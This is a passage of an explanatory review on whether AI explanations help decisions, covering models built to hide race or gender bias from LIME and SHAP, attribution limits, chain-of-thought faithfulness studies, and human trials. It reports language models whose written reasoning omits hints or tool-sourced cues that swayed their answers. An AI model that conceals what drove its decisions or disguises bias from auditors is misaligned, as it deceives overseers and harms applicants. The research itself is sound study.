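e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

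Here f decides purely by race or gender, and ψ decides by a harmless decoy feature. Real people get f's biased decision, while LIME and SHAP mostly get ψ's harmless one. The table gives the share of test cases in which the explanation ranked the decoy first instead of race or gender.

| Data | Real basis for decisions | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Crime in US communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
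| German credit | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The models built to hide their bias from LIME made the intended biased decision in every real test case, but those built to hide it from SHAP did so in only 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the data.

On the COMPAS data, changing LIME's neighbourhood or the number of groups SHAP uses for comparison did not expose the trick. Switching methods worked better, since models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. A regulator could also have compared approval rates by gender, without the explanations. This would easily expose a model that decides by gender alone, because it approves everyone of one gender and nobody of the other, but a subtler bias would be harder to find. The experiment is a good reason not to accept a lender's LIME or SHAP charts as proof that its model is fair, though it doesn't show that any lender uses this trick.

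### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Even when a bank is honest and its explanation method is perfectly faithful, the explanations can change for no reason the applicant would recognise. Suppose again that the bank's late-fee column always matches its missed-payment column. One training run may produce a model that uses only missed payments, and the next a model that uses only late fees. The two models make identical predictions, but a faithful ranking puts missed payments higher for the first model and late fees higher for the second.

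*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated like this, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete. In the example, a bank that wants the same ranking after every retraining has to misdescribe one of the models or leave the two features tied. A tie seems better for a loan officer, since the data give no reason to prefer either feature. But an auditor who needs to know which feature this model uses couldn't learn that from a tie.

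### What an attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more damaging result about a single model, which applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the average or reference prediction. It is *linear* if, when the model is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, a feature's credit depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

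The theorem also assumes that the feature varies over a range, as income does, and that some comparison cases lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The model must come from a family flexible enough to behave one way near this applicant and quite differently elsewhere, as neural networks usually can.

Now take any two ways the model might behave near the applicant, such as the risk rising with his debt or falling with it. Someone who sees only the credit for debt has to say which is true. Whatever rule she uses,

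lowest chance of recognising a rising model + lowest chance of recognising a falling model ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no way of reading the credit is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

For example, if debt is a model's only feature, its SHAP credit is the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose two such models each give him a risk of 0.60 and have an average of 0.30, so his debt gets a credit of 0.30 in both. Around his level of debt, risk could rise with debt in the first model and fall in the second. The second can still have the same average because of its predictions for people whose debts are very different from his. The officer therefore can't tell from the credit whether paying off some of his debt would help him.

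The theorem is about the worst case, so SHAP could still do well on the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including one on credit approvals, with ten neural networks for each. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the prediction, and whether the prediction was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

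This rules out relying on SHAP or Integrated Gradients alone to advise an applicant which way to change something. It also rules out using a credit near zero to conclude that a model doesn't use a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, which concluded that entry requirements with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the survival result, although such values can't guarantee that.

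The credits still correctly divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction. Most methods describe linear models correctly, and the gradient is reliable for very small changes. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, but that doesn't mean LIME is reliable.

Anyone who can run the model can also test directly how a change affects its prediction, for instance by entering the application again without the debt. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features checked together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's sensitivity to ten watermark pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the prediction cannot change too abruptly. But an officer usually wants to know about only one or two changes, and for that, rerunning the model takes little computation and is more reliable than any attribution.

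### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so the hint should appear in the reasoning if the reasoning is faithful.

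In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models mentioned a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

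These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count acknowledgements. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier figure, and Young thinks more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement partly explain the increase. For the same set of responses, acknowledgement of the professor's opinion was 53.9% when a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and 97.3% under a method that began with a keyword search and counted any mention. So the rise from 25% and 39% to Young's average of about 70% does not show that models have become more honest.

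By a rough keyword count, acknowledgments of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A loan officer who reads only the final recommendation could therefore miss an influence that appears in the model's reasoning.

Workplace systems also take cues from files and emails. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to them. Every model's reasoning recorded this less often when the information came from a tool, such as one that retrieves emails, than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also recorded it less often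 when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when they had a summary.

Telling the models to credit their sources did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between how open they were about cues from tools and cues in the user's message for seven models, but for four of those this was mainly because they became less open about cues in the user's message. The test used opinion questions, not credit decisions, but the result is worrying for a bank whose system drafts loan memos from internal files. If an email shows that a manager wants more loans approved, the memo may favor approval without the email appearing in the model's reasoning.

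Newer commercial models are harder to assess because companies release only summaries of their reasoning. *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work* covers models including Claude Fable 5 and finds them more faithful about wrong hints than right ones, but a hint missing from a summary may have appeared in the full reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't describe everything that happens in a large network. This is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", and also a reason not to train models simply to mention hints. But the distinction is less helpful to a loan officer if the omitted influence is the one she would have objected to.

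A model can also mention a hint and still write reasoning that played no part in its answer. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) therefore separates disclosing a hint from relying on the written steps. Researchers test reliance by deleting or corrupting a step and seeing whether the answer changes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one of these measures may not improve it on others.

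An explanation can be unfaithful even without a planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models that answer yes both when asked if X is greater than Y and when asked if Y is greater than X, with reasoning to support each answer. The paper tests explanations with counterfactual experiments, and an officer can do something similar. If a language model recommends refusal and gives a missed payment as its reason, she can remove the missed payment from the file and ask again, preferably several times because the answers may vary.

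### When a decision needs a faithful explanation

A faithful explanation may still not help with a decision. Suppose an X-ray model always relies on the same patch of lung, so a faithful heatmap colours that patch for every patient. The heatmap would help someone check that the model uses the right part of the image. But it would be the same for a patient with a risk of 0.7 and one with a risk of 0.1, so it can't help the doctor decide which of them needs a biopsy.

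Information can be useful without describing the model. Suppose the credit model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 0.35, below the bank's limit of 0.40, but 600 of 1,000 comparable past borrowers defaulted. If those borrowers are comparable, their record is a good reason to refuse him, however the model arrived at its score. The similar past cases that outperformed LIME and SHAP in the chest X-ray example from Guo and colleagues also did not describe the model's calculation.

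Faithfulness matters most when someone wants to correct the model using private information. Suppose an explanation lists missed payments as a reason for an applicant's high risk score, but the model never counted them. A loan officer who knows the applicant was in hospital at the time might lower the score to allow for them. She would be subtracting a risk that was not in the score, and might approve a loan she should refuse.

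## Testing whether people decide better with explanations

A bank can find out whether explanations help its loan officers by randomly giving them to some officers and not to others. The bank can still draw the wrong conclusion if it compares the wrong groups or measures the wrong thing.

### What a trial has to compare

A sound trial measures the accuracy of people alone, the machine alone, people with the machine's prediction, and people with the prediction and an explanation. Suppose officers are right 57.5% of the time alone and 71% of the time with a prediction and an explanation. In Hilgard's experiment, a prediction without an explanation raised loan workers' accuracy from 57.5% to 70%. If the officers are like those workers, the explanation accounts for only one point of their 13.5-point gain. And if the machine alone is right 73% of the time, the officers would do better by copying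 it.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) included all of these comparisons. Its 300 participants judged either whether defendants would reoffend or whether people in census records had high incomes. Each explanation was a short rule listing facts about the person being judged that were enough to determine the model's prediction, whatever that person's other details. On the census task, participants did better with predictions than without them, but adding explanations made no significant difference. On the reoffending task, neither predictions nor explanations helped significantly. Of the 200 participants who saw predictions, only 14 were more accurate than the model, and ten of those had seen no explanation.

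A trial can also compare explanations with something simpler, such as the estimated probability that the machine's prediction is correct. If officers decide equally well with that number, the bank doesn't need the explanation.

The trial should also reward accuracy. Bansal and colleagues paid participants five cents for each review they classified correctly, plus a bonus of 50 cents for getting more than 90% right or a dollar for more than 95%. The machine was right 84% of the time, so nobody could earn a bonus by copying it.

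Researchers can set the machine's error rate by choosing the test cases, but that choice affects how well people do compared with the machine. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, point out that most trials test the machine on cases like those in its training data, where it performs best and people have the least to add. They also used unfamiliar cases, such as younger defendants for a model trained on older ones. People with the machine's help came closer to its accuracy on these cases than on familiar ones, and when predicting reoffending they occasionally did slightly better than the machine.

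### Measuring agreement and error recovery separately

An explanation can make people better at using right predictions and worse at catching wrong ones. Overall accuracy combines the two effects:

accuracy = q × A + (1 − q) × R

Here q is the share of predictions that are right, and A is how often people agree with those. R is *error recovery*, the share of wrong predictions that people reject and replace with the right answer. If the only choices are to approve or refuse, rejecting a wrong prediction gives the right answer. If there are five possible answers, someone can reject a wrong prediction and pick another wrong answer, which doesn't count as recovery.

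Suppose an explanation raises officers' agreement with right predictions from 90% to 95% but lowers their error recovery from 50% to 30%. Its effect on accuracy depends on how good the machine is:

| Share of predictions that are right | Accuracy without the explanation | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | 69% |
| 80% | 82% | 82% |
| 95% | 88% | 92% |

In a trial with the 80% machine, the explanation wouldn't change overall accuracy, but officers would accept 14 of the machine's 20 mistakes in every 100 cases instead of 10. If those mistakes are bad loans, the bank would lose money. A trial that reports both rates also lets a bank estimate the effect for a machine with a different error rate, as long as its officers would behave in roughly the same way.

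### Why trust ratings and guessing tests mislead

Running a full trial of whether explanations improve decisions takes effort, so researchers often instead ask people how much they trust or like an explanation, or test whether it helps them guess what the model will predict.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared these shortcuts with real decisions. Participants saw photos of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In one experiment, participants guessed what the AI would decide, and in another they judged the meals themselves with the AI's help.

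Participants trusted and preferred the similar meals when guessing, but the ingredient lists when deciding. Yet when deciding, they noticed the AI's mistakes better with the similar meals. A designer who went by the ratings from the decision task would therefore have chosen the explanation that made mistakes harder to notice. Ratings from the guessing task were higher for the better explanation, but only by luck, since they didn't predict what people would prefer when deciding.

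Buçinca and colleagues think that guessing tests mislead because they force people to study the machine. People making a decision can ignore an explanation, and often will if reading it takes effort. The researchers also asked some people to think aloud while deciding, and concluded that this too may have made them think harder than usual.

Other experiments have found similar gaps between ratings and performance. Bansal and colleagues had people judge beer reviews with help from an AI. Of those who saw explanations written by an expert, 70% found the help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate. Liu and colleagues let people change the facts of a case and see how the prediction changed. When the task was to predict reoffending, this made people more likely to find the help useful but didn't improve their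 decisions. It also made them more likely to name race and age as important features. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when misleading explanations hid the bias.

### AI models as stand-ins for participants

Trials on people are slow and expensive, so *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested whether AI models could take part instead. It adapted five earlier human studies for 14 AI models and checked whether the explanations ranked in the same order as they had with people. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

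This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random ordering of three conditions would give a positive correlation half the time. Among three conditions, a correlation of 0.5 means that two neighbouring conditions have swapped places, so the stand-ins may have ranked the wrong condition first.

Only one of the five studies tested how people decide with a machine's advice. In its main task, predicting incomes, people did best when the advice came with similar past cases, second best with no advice, and worst when the advice came with the important features marked. Four of the 14 models reproduced that order exactly. In a second task, on short biographies, the models did so well without advice that explanations could do little to improve their results.

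A more basic problem is that explanations help mainly by making up for people's shortcomings, which an AI model may not share. A model that reads every number on a screen can't show whether a loan officer would find the screen overwhelming. Kenny and colleagues recommend using AI models to supplement trials on people rather than replace them, for instance to decide which explanations to try first.

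### Apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested readable models in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The groups differed only in whether the model used all eight facts or just two (the number of bathrooms and the floor area), and whether participants saw its formula. For almost every apartment, the two models predicted the same price. The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

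The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, they worked through twelve more. For each one, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms. The model's predictions for these were far too high because it did not account for the mismatch.

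People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood it better. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed the predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model and couldn't see its formula. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, because the model's prices were more accurate on average than the users' own.

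Seeing a formula also made people worse at noticing a large mistake. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who didn't. For the apartment with two bathrooms, people who saw a formula made worse estimates than people who didn't, and people with no model made the best estimates.

A second experiment with 750 people divided the prices by ten, in case New York's prices had confused participants, and got much the same results. In both experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, strayed furthest from them on ordinary apartments, and made the least accurate estimates, even though the model's whole calculation was on the screen.

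In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they saw any model and then had a chance to revise their estimates. This allowed the researchers to measure the *weight of advice*, which is how far people move towards a prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |prediction − first estimate|

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their own estimate toward a prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between the readable two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature one, and calling the opaque model a "Human Expert" did not change it significantly. This time, people who saw a formula corrected the large mistakes about as well as everyone else. They had already looked at each apartment on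 its own, so they may have noticed the odd layouts before the formula could distract them.

The fourth experiment tested that idea on 800 people, some of whom saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the prediction. The warning improved people's estimates, and among those who saw it, the formula no longer made a significant difference. This result fits the researchers' explanation that the formula overloads people with information, but doesn't prove it. The formula might instead have made the inflated price more convincing, and the warning could have counteracted that too.

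These experiments are strong evidence that people can understand a model better without deciding better. The evidence that readability makes a model's mistakes harder to notice is narrower, since it comes from a few very unusual apartments and one simple kind of model. Participants were members of the public who were paid a flat fee, so they had little reason to examine a formula. People shown the two-feature model could also see six facts that it ignored, and may have thought it crude.

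The formula helped the researchers themselves design the misleading apartments, because its coefficients showed that the model would overvalue bathrooms. A bank might therefore show the formula to the staff who check the model, and warn loan officers when an application is unusual.

### Fake reviews, beer reviews and logic questions

In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, some people saw the machine's reasons, shown by highlighting the important words, but not its answer. This helped only slightly, while showing the answer without the highlighting raised accuracy by about 21% in relative terms.

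People did even better when they also saw how accurate the machine was, but they did not use the accuracy figure very well. When Lai and Tan showed people false figures, those people followed the machine more often than people who saw no figure, even when the stated accuracy was low. People judged the figure better when it was written as a frequency, such as 5 out of 10.

The machine was so much better than people at this task that they could improve just by accepting its answers. Bansal and colleagues found the same problem in earlier experiments on subjects such as loan defaults, house prices and diagnosis. In every experiment they listed, the machine alone did better than people using it with explanations. Such experiments can't show whether explanations help people recognise the machine's mistakes.

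Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the machine were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged beer reviews, book reviews or logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam. The results for beer reviews were:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| Machine alone | 84% |
| People who saw the prediction and the machine's confidence | 89% |
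| People who also saw the words that counted most towards the prediction | 88% |

On all three tasks, people with the machine's help did better than people alone or the machine alone, a result called complementarity. But explanations never improved accuracy significantly over showing the machine's confidence. With about 100 people per group, the experiment would probably have detected a large benefit on the beer reviews.

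The overall difference was small, but for beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the machine's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations helped people catch the machine's mistakes. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned to rely on the machine less after seeing it get easy reviews wrong.

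The researchers also tried showing evidence for the two most likely answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with these low-confidence predictions less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Doubting a prediction helps only if the person can work out the right answer, and an explanation that raises suspicion doesn't necessarily help them do that.

### Faulty explanations

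If people use an explanation to check a prediction, an absurd explanation should make them trust the prediction less. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested this by asking 1,058 people to guess ages from photos of faces. All the predictions shown came from the same good model. Some participants saw heatmaps made from that model with Integrated Gradients. Others saw heatmaps from a flawed model that had learned to use the background, or random heatmaps that didn't focus on the face.

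| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| The photo only | 10.0 |
| The photo and the prediction | 8.4 |
| The same, with a good heatmap | 8.0 |
| The same, with the flawed model's heatmap | 8.5 |
| The same, with a random heatmap | 8.7 |

The model alone was off by 8.5 years. The differences between the heatmaps were not statistically significant. Giving the machine a name and a face ("Pat") worked as well as the good heatmap, with an average error of 8.0 years.

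Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's prediction. Faulty heatmaps did not significantly lower trust. Participants rated the good explanations 5.37 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, and the random ones 4.71. Some people noticed the problem. One wrote that the machine did a poor job of recognising faces, but followed it anyway because the ages sounded mostly right.

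That participant's reasoning was sensible. The predictions were equally good whichever heatmap came with them, so people lost nothing by ignoring a bad heatmap. The experiment also does not rule out a moderate effect, in which the random heatmaps moved people's guesses as much as 1.5 years further from the prediction.

Faulty explanations matter more when the predictions are wrong too. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) studied this with clinicians from hospitals in 13 American states. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could reduce the harm from biased AI, but that nobody had established whether they did. The clinicians read descriptions of patients and saw AI predictions, some from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians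 also saw image explanations.

Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with ordinary predictions and explanations, but fell by 11.3 points when the predictions were biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, explanations did not reduce this loss, even though they showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

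Unlike the people guessing ages, these clinicians would have benefited from noticing the model's flaw. To benefit, a clinician had to look at the highlighted area, work out what the model was responding to, realise that it had nothing to do with the diagnosis, and then diagnose the patient without the model's help. The patients were only descriptions in a survey. Clinicians might take more care with patients on a ward, but they might also have less time.

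This result is more informative than most because the participants were experts, whereas 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review of reliance on AI used novices. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another medical experiment with experts, in which explanations added little to the AI's predictions. The 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant.

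### Visual puzzles

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used language models to write some of the explanations. The participants were all university students with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and they earned money for each right answer.

In the first of three studies, 27 people solved puzzles by picking which of eight panels completed a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally either a heatmap or an explanation written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model. They could change their answer at each step.

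| | Alone | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The explanation made people more confident but no more accurate. Their accuracy improved because of the prediction, which did not raise their confidence. A loan officer who felt surer after reading an explanation could therefore overestimate how much it had helped.

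Participants saw on the screen that the AI was about 76% accurate. But judging from the percentages in the paper, the AI was right in only 108 (52%) of the 206 cases where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. An officer deciding whether to overrule a machine needs to know how often it is right when they disagree, and this can be much lower than its overall accuracy.

In the second study, 100 people each solved ten harder puzzles. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Without the AI's answer, people were right 24.6% of the time, and the groups that saw it were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time. None of the additions to the prediction made a significant difference.

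The estimates for error recovery varied widely. People who saw Claude's explanations recovered from 16.2% of its wrong answers (13 of 80), while people who saw the probability that another model gave to each option recovered from 37.5% (30 of 80). Each group had 20 people, who each saw four wrong predictions. The differences across the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), so they justify running a larger trial but not choosing probabilities over explanations.

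The ranking might also change with a more accurate AI. People who saw Claude's explanations agreed with 84.2% of right answers, compared with 75.8% for people who saw probabilities. In the study, the people who saw explanations still decided correctly less often, by about three and a half points. If both groups behaved the same way with an AI that was right 80% of the time, people would decide correctly 70.6% of the time with explanations and 68.1% with probabilities.

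### Law-school logic questions

The third study tested 80 people, in four groups, using ten LSAT questions. The AI was again right on 60% of the questions. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, the probabilities and one set of explanations. The other set came from an expert and was the one Bansal and colleagues had used.

| What people saw besides the prediction | Agreement with right predictions | Error recovery | Accuracy |
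|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations led to significantly higher accuracy than anything else in the study, and only the people who read them did better than the AI alone. This is an exception to the pattern in the earlier experiments. Participants also rated these explanations highest for clarity, understanding and trust, so ratings sometimes agree with performance.

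People were 24 points more accurate with the language model's explanations than with the prediction alone. By the formula for accuracy, 16 of those points came from accepting more of the AI's right answers and eight from correcting more of its wrong ones. People who saw only the prediction rejected more than a third of the AI's right answers, so the explanations mostly reduced underreliance. Even with the explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

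Each group had only 20 people, and everyone answered the same ten questions, so a few unusually helpful explanations could account for much of the gain. The paper gives exactly the same test statistic for error recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake and makes the evidence on error recovery less certain. Since nobody answered these questions without the AI, the study can't establish augmentation or complementarity. In the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people working alone got about two thirds of the LSAT questions right, but those were a different selection of questions.

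Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons are easier to use when the problem is also written, because a reader can compare each step of the argument with the question. For the puzzles, people had to translate sentences back into shapes. But the two studies also used different AI models, and the quality of the explanations may have differed, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered.

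## When explanations help: feedback, effort and the kind of task

Researchers can pool many experiments and look for what the successful ones have in common, but the experiments also differ in ways that nobody recorded.

### The pooled evidence

Experiments measure performance on different scales, so a pooled analysis converts the results to a common unit. One such unit, *Hedges' g*, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. If the standard deviation of loan officers' accuracy is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a gain of 5 percentage points.

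The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments. On average, people with a machine's help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is called augmentation. But they did worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23), so there was no complementarity on average.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the machine did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the machine did better, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule a machine. The bird classification experiment, where people and the machine did better together than apart, also included a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, with the same interface and an equally accurate machine. On the reviews, people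 alone were right 55% of the time, the machine 73%, and the two together 69%.

The kind of task also mattered. Complementarity was negative (g = −0.27) when people chose from a fixed set of options, as a loan officer does, and positive (g = 0.19) when they created something, such as a text or an image. The positive figure is based on only 34 effects and isn't clearly above zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

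Neither explanations nor showing the machine's confidence made a significant difference in this review. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, asked more narrowly what an explanation adds to a prediction, pooling 27 articles whose experiments compared separate groups of people.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
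| Prediction and explanation, against prediction only | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without the studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

A study is at risk of bias if, for example, the researchers don't report how they assigned people to groups, or leave many participants out of the analysis. Explanations produced a gain of 0.05 standard deviations in the studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. If officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the gain in the low-risk studies equals half a percentage point.

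The estimate has changed little in four years. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered only nine articles and found a gain of 0.59 over no help and 0.07 over a prediction alone. The second figure was far from significant at the time (interval −0.15 to 0.30).

Haag's small positive effect is compatible with the larger review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found no significant effect. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that used explanations with experiments that didn't, and the results varied so much for other reasons that a difference of 0.09 would be almost impossible to see. Haag compared groups within the same experiment, which removes most of that variation. The large gains over unaided people are also similar (0.64 and 0.52), and both come mostly from the prediction.

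Haag's data suggest that the average near zero doesn't conceal many cases where explanations help a lot or do harm. Five of his 68 estimates accounted for most of the variation, and the rest were fairly consistent with a single small effect. The effect also didn't differ significantly by type of explanation, with gains of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Single experiments sometimes find larger differences between types. In an exploratory analysis of two tasks, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that similar cases reduced overreliance and helped people achieve complementarity, while feature attributions led people to follow wrong predictions. Even so, designers can't predict much about an explanation's effect from its type alone.

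### Finding out who was right

*Outcome feedback* means telling people the right answer after each decision. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the machine. They reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that the typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice or feedback. Only ten of the papers included a group that received feedback.

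Among experiments with explanations, complementarity differed sharply between those with and without feedback:

| Experiments with explanations | Number of effects | g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Among experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

Explanations and feedback plausibly work together. Suppose explanations show a loan officer that the model gives late fees a lot of weight. If she then learns that several applicants with late fees repaid anyway, she can start to discount that reason. Without the feedback, she would never find out that the reason was a poor one. If she had only the feedback, she would know that the model had been wrong about those applicants but not what to look for in the next one.

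However, the evidence for this is only a correlation between studies. None of the 74 papers randomly varied which participants got feedback. The positive figure comes from at most ten papers, and its interval includes zero. Researchers who give feedback may also choose tasks on which people do better with a machine anyway, perhaps ones where the right answer is obvious once someone points it out. Berger and colleagues adjusted for the other factors in the original review one at a time, and the association with feedback stayed positive in all 12 analyses. But they couldn't adjust for factors that weren't recorded, and they call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

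The benefit may be larger than it looks, because most studies report average performance over a whole session, including the early decisions people made before they had learned anything. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had decision-by-decision data, participants came to follow a more accurate machine over time only when they had useful information to learn from.

### Physicians who kept believing a wrong label

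In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 223 physicians immediate feedback and found that most kept trusting a mistaken AI. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. The AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

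The labels were meaningless, and recovery rates did not differ between the labelled groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118, 70% recovered with or without the drug. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers measured effectiveness by subtracting the recovery rate without the drug from the rate with it, so the correct ratings were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

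| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: share given the drug | 89% | 56% |
| First experiment: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Second experiment: share given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Second experiment: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The small number of patients partly excuses the first result. A typical physician gave the drug to about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, so a gap of 10 or 15 percentage points between the groups' recovery rates would often arise by chance. A physician who began by believing the label therefore had only weak evidence against it. The second result is harder to excuse, because the physicians saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients recover at the same rate and still concluded that the drug worked. Some may have misread the question and reported the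 recovery rate among treated patients, which was 70%.

The physicians' choices also limited what they could learn. In the first experiment they left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they hardly saw what happened to such patients without the drug. Vinas and colleagues add that it may be sensible to defer to a classification system when the disease is unfamiliar, and the physicians were not told whether this one had been validated.

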